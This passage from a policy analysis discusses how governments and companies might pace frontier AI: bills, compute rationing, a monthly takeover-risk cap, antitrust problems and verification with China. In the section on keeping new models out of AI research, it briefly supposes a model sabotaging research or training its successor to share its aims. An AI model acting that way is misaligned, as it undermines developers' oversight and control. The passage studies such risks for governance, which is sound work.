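| FRONTIER Act | A general framework for overseeing frontier AI | In the House by July |
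| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal AI rules with sponsors from both parties | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Enforceable standards, and government access to models 45 days before release | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on September 29 |
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar bill | Rules on catastrophic risk | Still in preparation on September 29 |

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows a vote in minutes but lets a single senator block the bill. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

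Forty-five days should be enough for some useful tests. OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability, though it knew the model far better than any outsider would. But the 45 days count back from public release, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. This rule alone would not have covered that model, though the bill's security standards might have. The 72-hour reporting limit would also need a clear starting point, either the incident or its discovery, because OpenAI took days to discover the break-in.

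Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal standard to deal with what he called the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a point about haste, because the bill was so new that it had no number. But one objection can hold up a bill for months, and his alternative wasn't ready.

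Another Democratic senator, Brian Schatz, said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election, and otherwise take up the issue after it. A disaster would probably give a law enough votes to pass, but it would also be a bad time to write one, since legislators would be in a hurry and might focus on preventing a repeat of it.

Support for stronger rules does not split neatly along party lines. For national security reasons, the Republican senator Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing before release, and Obernolte's fellow sponsor is a Democrat. Three days after Amodei's essay, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described the push by Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal for a vote. Urgency had united some members, but not a majority.

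The next Congress may be more willing to act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that Democratic control of both chambers from January could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that a bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opportunity to pass a modest law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

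Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Congress may be unable to pass more than a modest law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will more likely than not have surpassed the best human researchers well before then.

### A deadline that lets the model through

A law's effect can depend on a small clause about timing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal from June 2026, would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, with a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

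Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year and five developers each submit three. CAISI would evaluate 12 of the 15, and developers could release the other three without an evaluation. If each developer doubled its pace to six models a year, they could release 18 of 30 without an evaluation, so the share would rise from a fifth to three-fifths under the same law. Khan makes the general point that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded.

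Even a completed evaluation would not let CAISI block a release. The developer would only have to publish the findings and explain its response, so a missed deadline would mainly deprive the public of a warning. That warning could still matter a great deal, because releasing a model the government had just called dangerous would embarrass a company. Developers could also face lawsuits after serious harm, but Khan notes that these can't undo a catastrophe.

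OpenAI has reasonable arguments for the clause. It doesn't want a slow agency to block gradual releases, and it would introduce the requirement only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. It would also limit evaluations to the most capable systems and specify which updates needed a new one, which would reduce the workload. These conditions make missed deadlines less likely at first, but they don't help if the number of new models later grows faster than CAISI's staff. Waiting for CAISI to be ready could also delay the requirement past the time when it would be most useful.

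Under the opposite default, no model could come out until CAISI had finished evaluating it. A shortage of staff would then slow the whole industry, and officials could punish a company by delaying its evaluation. Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline would trigger a limited extension, giving evaluators a chance to finish without making developers wait indefinitely. The law would also need to pause the deadline when a developer was slow to provide access or answer questions, since otherwise a company could benefit from its own delays.

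In June, Anthropic suggested a system like the one for aircraft safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. On October 16, Politico published a more limited, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

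Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would have to prove the danger, and with a new model that proof may not exist yet. Officials could have good reasons to suspect a serious danger for weeks before they could persuade a judge that it was imminent.

### State laws and attempts to override them

States have moved faster than Congress. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted frontier safety laws, and California's is already in force. The California and New York laws require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and California's also protects employees who report serious dangers. All three laws aim mainly to make companies disclose what they do, an approach Winter and Bullock consider much more realistic than a ban on frontier development.

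The laws' own sponsors doubt that this is enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) wrote that AI's advances would probably "exceed the current speed of government action". They therefore asked the companies to agree among themselves on a way to pace development while legislators kept working. Politicians usually have reason to exaggerate what their laws achieve, so this admission is fairly strong evidence that lawmaking is too slow.

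The administration has tried to discourage or replace state rules. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) would withhold federal AI funding from states with burdensome regulations, though the administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". The White House's National Policy Framework for AI (2026) went further, proposing to override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, but it has not become law. Anthropic's leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

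A single national standard has advantages. Khan notes that the existing state laws, the European code and the companies' voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer may have to describe the same incident in several ways, which takes up safety staff's time without making anyone safer. OpenAI proposes that Congress copy what the state laws have in common, add a role for CAISI and then override state laws that deal with the same risks.

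Congress can suspend state laws on the day a federal law takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests and standards meant to replace them, and developers could face neither in the meantime. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act as combining a freeze on state laws with audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The audits would fill part of the gap if there were enough qualified auditors from the start, but Khan doubts that there are. Congress could avoid the problem by letting each state law stand until the federal rule that replaces it is working.

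A three-year freeze that began in early 2027 would last until 2030. If progress continued at twice its old speed, AI would change as much in those three years as it used to in six, and states could not respond until after most of the AI Futures Project's predicted milestones had passed.

### Delays in Europe

The European Union's AI Act provides evidence for both sides of this argument. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that governments are bad at predicting technology. But it also shows that an early bill can be useful even when it misses the most important development, because legislators could add the new rules to an existing draft.

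The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission published the first draft. OpenAI's best-known model at the time of that draft was GPT-3, and the company released GPT-5 within days of the duties taking effect.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the law, which covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Its duties were due to apply in August 2026, but under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Khan expects the same problem with a federal law in the United States. The proposal did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, so it delayed regulation of how people use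 AI more than regulation of frontier models.

Economic rivalry adds to the pressure for delay in Europe as well. Winter and Bullock cite a review in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, urged the EU to concentrate on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". Postponing a rule until the standards exist is sensible if officials use the time to finish them, but if they postpone it mainly to help European companies catch up, they will have the same reason to postpone it again at the new deadline.

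## How a slower pace could be set and checked

A law that slowed AI development would have to limit something officials can measure. Nobody can measure an AI system's danger directly, so most proposals limit something related to it, such as how companies use their computing power.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options in August 2026, a week after the employees' statement. It proposed starting with the simplest and working towards the most difficult, using only one of the two options in the middle of the table. Auditors from the government or an independent organisation would check compliance and have the same access as the company's own staff.

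| Option | What auditors check | How a company could get around it | When it slows progress most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | That all compute serves customers | Prepare training data in advance | Immediately |
| Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute | Get training data back from customers, or pass off capability research as safety research | Early in the takeoff period |
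| Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | Which models staff use, and for what | Disguise AI research as other work | Late in the takeoff period |
| Cap on assessed risk | The estimated chance of an AI takeover | Persuade the assessors that the danger is small | When assessors think the danger is greatest, probably late |

### Rationing computing power

A rule requiring companies to use all their chips to run existing models for customers would stop them from training new ones. This kind of pause would be fairly easy to check, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose it with essentially no preparation. But the rule would also stop any safety research that needs computing power, unless auditors could tell it apart from capability research. In Gan's model, most of the benefit of a pause comes from that safety research, so this kind of pause would be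 useful mainly as a stopgap.

Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would let some capability research continue. If a company used 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, it would have 5 percent left for improving its models. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would improve the models as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If the company had previously used half its compute for capability research, the effective share for that research would fall to 10 percent. By the formula Cotra uses, discoveries would then come at 45 percent of their old rate if people did all the research, but at 20 percent if AI did it, because AI researchers need compute too.

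The safety share requires companies to publish the research they do on the chips it covers, so no one has to judge what counts as safety. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, allow approved exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share once the system worked.

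Customers create another loophole, because a friendly company could use a model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. To prevent this, developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers do with their models.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how auditors could check the way companies divide their compute. Each company would log the chip time, model and purpose of every job it ran, and publish the totals. In their example, capability research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. They think simple logs would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company limited to 20 percent could secretly reach 26 percent, which is tolerable, but a company limited to 5 percent could reach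 11 percent, more than double its limit. Auditors could therefore enforce a moderate limit much more reliably than a severe one.

A fixed share also slows progress at the wrong time. A rule that made everything in Gan's scenario take twice as long would add 15 months before AI had made half of the takeoff period's capability gains, but only three months after that, when the models are most dangerous.

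### Keeping new models out of AI research

The nine-month rule would have the opposite effect, because the faster AI progresses, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one. If progress is slow, researchers lose little by using the older model, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule.

The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably sell a model to the public before using it in their own research, which would reverse the current gap between internal and public models.

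Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model counted as AI research, which can look much like ordinary programming. The AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use newer models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exceptions if companies abused them. Companies might also try to make a model look older by updating it under the same name, so the law would have to define when training was finished.

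### What 1 percent a month means

The AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal system is a cap on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, or using a more expensive design whose reasoning people can read. Limits on compute give companies no reason to do the last two.

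In the project's example, which Gan also used, a cap lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Under that cap, each of three frontier companies could cause an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

Three companies over a full-speed takeoff period of 18 months make 54 company-months. If each one carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of getting through all of them is

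0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.58

so the total risk is about 42 percent. At full speed, each company would cause about 2.5 percent a month. But this arithmetic works only if takeoff still lasts 18 months, and the cap would probably make it longer.

| Frontier companies | Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% a month each | Monthly cap that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 17% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 18 months | 42% | 0.9% |
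| 3 | 30 months | 60% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 18 months | 60% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 30 months | 78% | 0.3% |

A company could therefore stay under the cap every month while the total risk rose well above 40 percent. A regulator would need to limit the total risk for the whole takeoff period and divide that limit among the companies, or tighten the monthly cap whenever takeoff lengthened or another company joined.

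Even a 1 percent risk per month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

More seriously, nobody can yet estimate the risk this precisely. METR called the risk from Anthropic's July models low without giving a percentage. If one assessor thought a company's risk was 0.1 percent a month and another thought it was 5 percent, their average would be about 2.6 percent, and the company's future would depend mainly on which assessors the government had chosen. Companies would also press assessors for favourable estimates. The cap is a good long-term aim, but it would work poorly as the first rule to rely on.

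The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members disagreed in August about whether to impose them immediately, but all wanted companies to start practising with milder ones, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. If governments wait, they may change their minds or argue about whether AI has reached the threshold until it is well past it.

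### Amodei's three steps

Amodei began his plan in September with checking rather than limits. Its three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order, are:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like that of employees check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
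2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures that such evaluators could monitor, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. This makes the AI Futures Project's options more practical, since all four need people inside the companies.

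At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

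Amodei's speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, is a shorter version of the nine-month rule, and Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. Eighteen months would fit two nine-month waits, six to nine waits of 60 to 90 days, or 39 two-week waits. Training also takes time, so there would be fewer model generations than these figures suggest, but a two-week wait could hardly limit how often AI builds better AI. It is more useful as practice and as time to test a model before it is used in the research. Anthropic might lengthen the two-week wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

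### The antitrust obstacle

A company can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but agreeing with its rivals to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

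Notifying rivals, checking compliance and punishing violators would make an agreement more effective, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they help prove that it exists. Felstead thinks companies would be legally safer if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to pause, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

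Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help the companies in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought anything from them. But the case could take years, and the companies would owe three times the damages if they lost.

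On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and news reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that he knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

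The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An obvious weakness in their case is that the company heads endorsed a slowdown in public without naming a speed or a date. But OpenAI's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and what they discussed could matter a great deal to the case.

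David Sacks in effect refused AI companies a waiver when he advised them to slow down without asking anyone's permission. The Trump administration has taken much the same view and called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks is right that a company acting alone doesn't need permission, but his advice doesn't help companies that will slow down only if their rivals do, which is the usual difficulty in models of an AI race. Even a friendly administration couldn't fully protect these companies by promising not to prosecute, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

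Companies may still have more freedom to cooperate on safety than this suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives them several ways to cooperate. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of information about threats from antitrust law (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), but sharing warnings is very different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

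Felstead would prefer that Congress require every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. That is a strong reason to set the pace by law, though Felstead sees no sign that Congress will do so soon.

### Checking an agreement with China

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have less to copy. An agreement with China could last for years or even decades, but it would be much harder to check.

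American auditors can talk to employees, protect whistleblowers and rely on the courts to punish a company that lies. None of this works well against a government, which could tamper with the chips or the software that reports on them. The AI Futures Project therefore wants checks in the hardware, such as network taps that monitor the data moving in and out of chips, and modifications that let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers would need to develop these quickly. Without them, the two countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to be sure neither was cheating.

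Governments would also have to find secret data centres, or "dark compute". A strict limit makes this problem worse. If a country used only 5 percent of its declared compute for capability research, a hidden site with a twentieth of the declared compute could match that research. At 20 percent, the hidden site would need to be four times as big. Governments would have to track chips from the factory as well as inspect known data centres, and start before they lost track of large numbers of chips.

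The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the American government and industry to form a consortium to develop verification technology. The consortium would provide chips for testing, offer prizes, and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation, which would be useful even if no agreement is reached.

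The talks between the two governments in 2026 produced much less than this. When President Xi visited the United States in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

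A hotline could help keep either country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what they may build or let anyone inspect a data centre. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare guidelines for rapid AI progress and ways to check compliance. Engineers from the two countries could test those checks together before their governments agree on any limits, which is a more realistic next step than a treaty.

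### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Critics of pacing suspect that leading AI companies want rules that will keep them ahead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

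A post archived by The Code that defends Anthropic's position replies that the company tries to propose measures that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's safety law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic would limit only the very best models and let others catch up.

That answers the objection for distant challengers, since holding back only the leader shortens its lead. It is less convincing for a company that has almost caught up, because it would face the same limit at the frontier and struggle to get ahead. Some limits would also accidentally favour established companies. OpenAI has more than a billion users and could easily devote 70 percent of its chips to customers, but a new company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. An exemption for small companies would solve this, provided it ended before they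 could build a frontier model.

Investors didn't seem to think Anthropic's own measures would hurt it much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Investors may have expected the measures to cost Anthropic little, or they may have expected rules to help it, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

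### Could governments abuse the power?

An official who can slow down AI companies can also use that power to punish an unfriendly one. This risk already exists. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". The administration suspended two Anthropic models, and it made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide the model into restricted tiers. It had a security reason in both cases, but companies and the public had little way to judge whether it treated the two companies equally.

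The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a cap on risk would be the easiest of its options to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A fixed share of compute applies equally to every company, and auditors can check it against records. A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations, but investigators could compare what happened with a clear rule. This is another reason to begin with compute, even though a well-run cap on risk would do more for safety.

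Concentration of power is a danger with or without pacing. IFP warns that if a leading company automates its research, its internal models could move far ahead of everyone else's and give it enormous economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Slowing that research would reduce the danger, and so would the nine-month rule if companies released models before using them internally. But pacing would give more power to whoever set the limits. If a handful of officials and evaluators could see every company's secrets and decide who could proceed, their power would need limits too. Amodei's plan to let states pass stricter laws would help a little, as would Anthropic's plan to use evaluators from several organisations. A law could also require evaluators to publish their findings and let companies appeal to a court.

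### Preparing without slowing down now

IFP thinks governments should prepare for pacing before deciding whether to use it. It found that AI is increasingly automating AI research, but the effect on overall progress is still unclear. It therefore suggests an "if-then" approach. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety. Even then, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

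IFP makes 23 recommendations that it considers worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They include:

- laws that require companies to report how they manage the risks of automated research, and that protect whistleblowers;
- at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would also write guidelines for rapid AI progress;
- better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of models.

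The paper also aims to avoid creating "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused" or putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. Its main argument for preparing now is that governments without a plan might do something drastic after a serious incident, such as adopting a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow safety research and useful applications along with everything else.

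This is the easiest programme for supporters of speed to accept, because almost none of it slows anyone down. But two parts of it conflict. China has already objected to chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, so tightening them could make it less willing to develop inspections with the United States. IFP expects a bigger lead to give the United States more leverage, but that would help only if China kept negotiating.

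The thresholds are the hardest part, and IFP leaves them for later. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous today might agree on what it would have to do to become dangerous, so setting thresholds in advance could bring them together. But before AI can do most of the research itself, experts would need to set the thresholds, and CAISI would need staff who could recognise when a company crossed one. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, that leaves about a year. The project's suggestion of small trial limits now would usefully add to IFP's plan, because auditors would find the loopholes while mistakes still did little harm.
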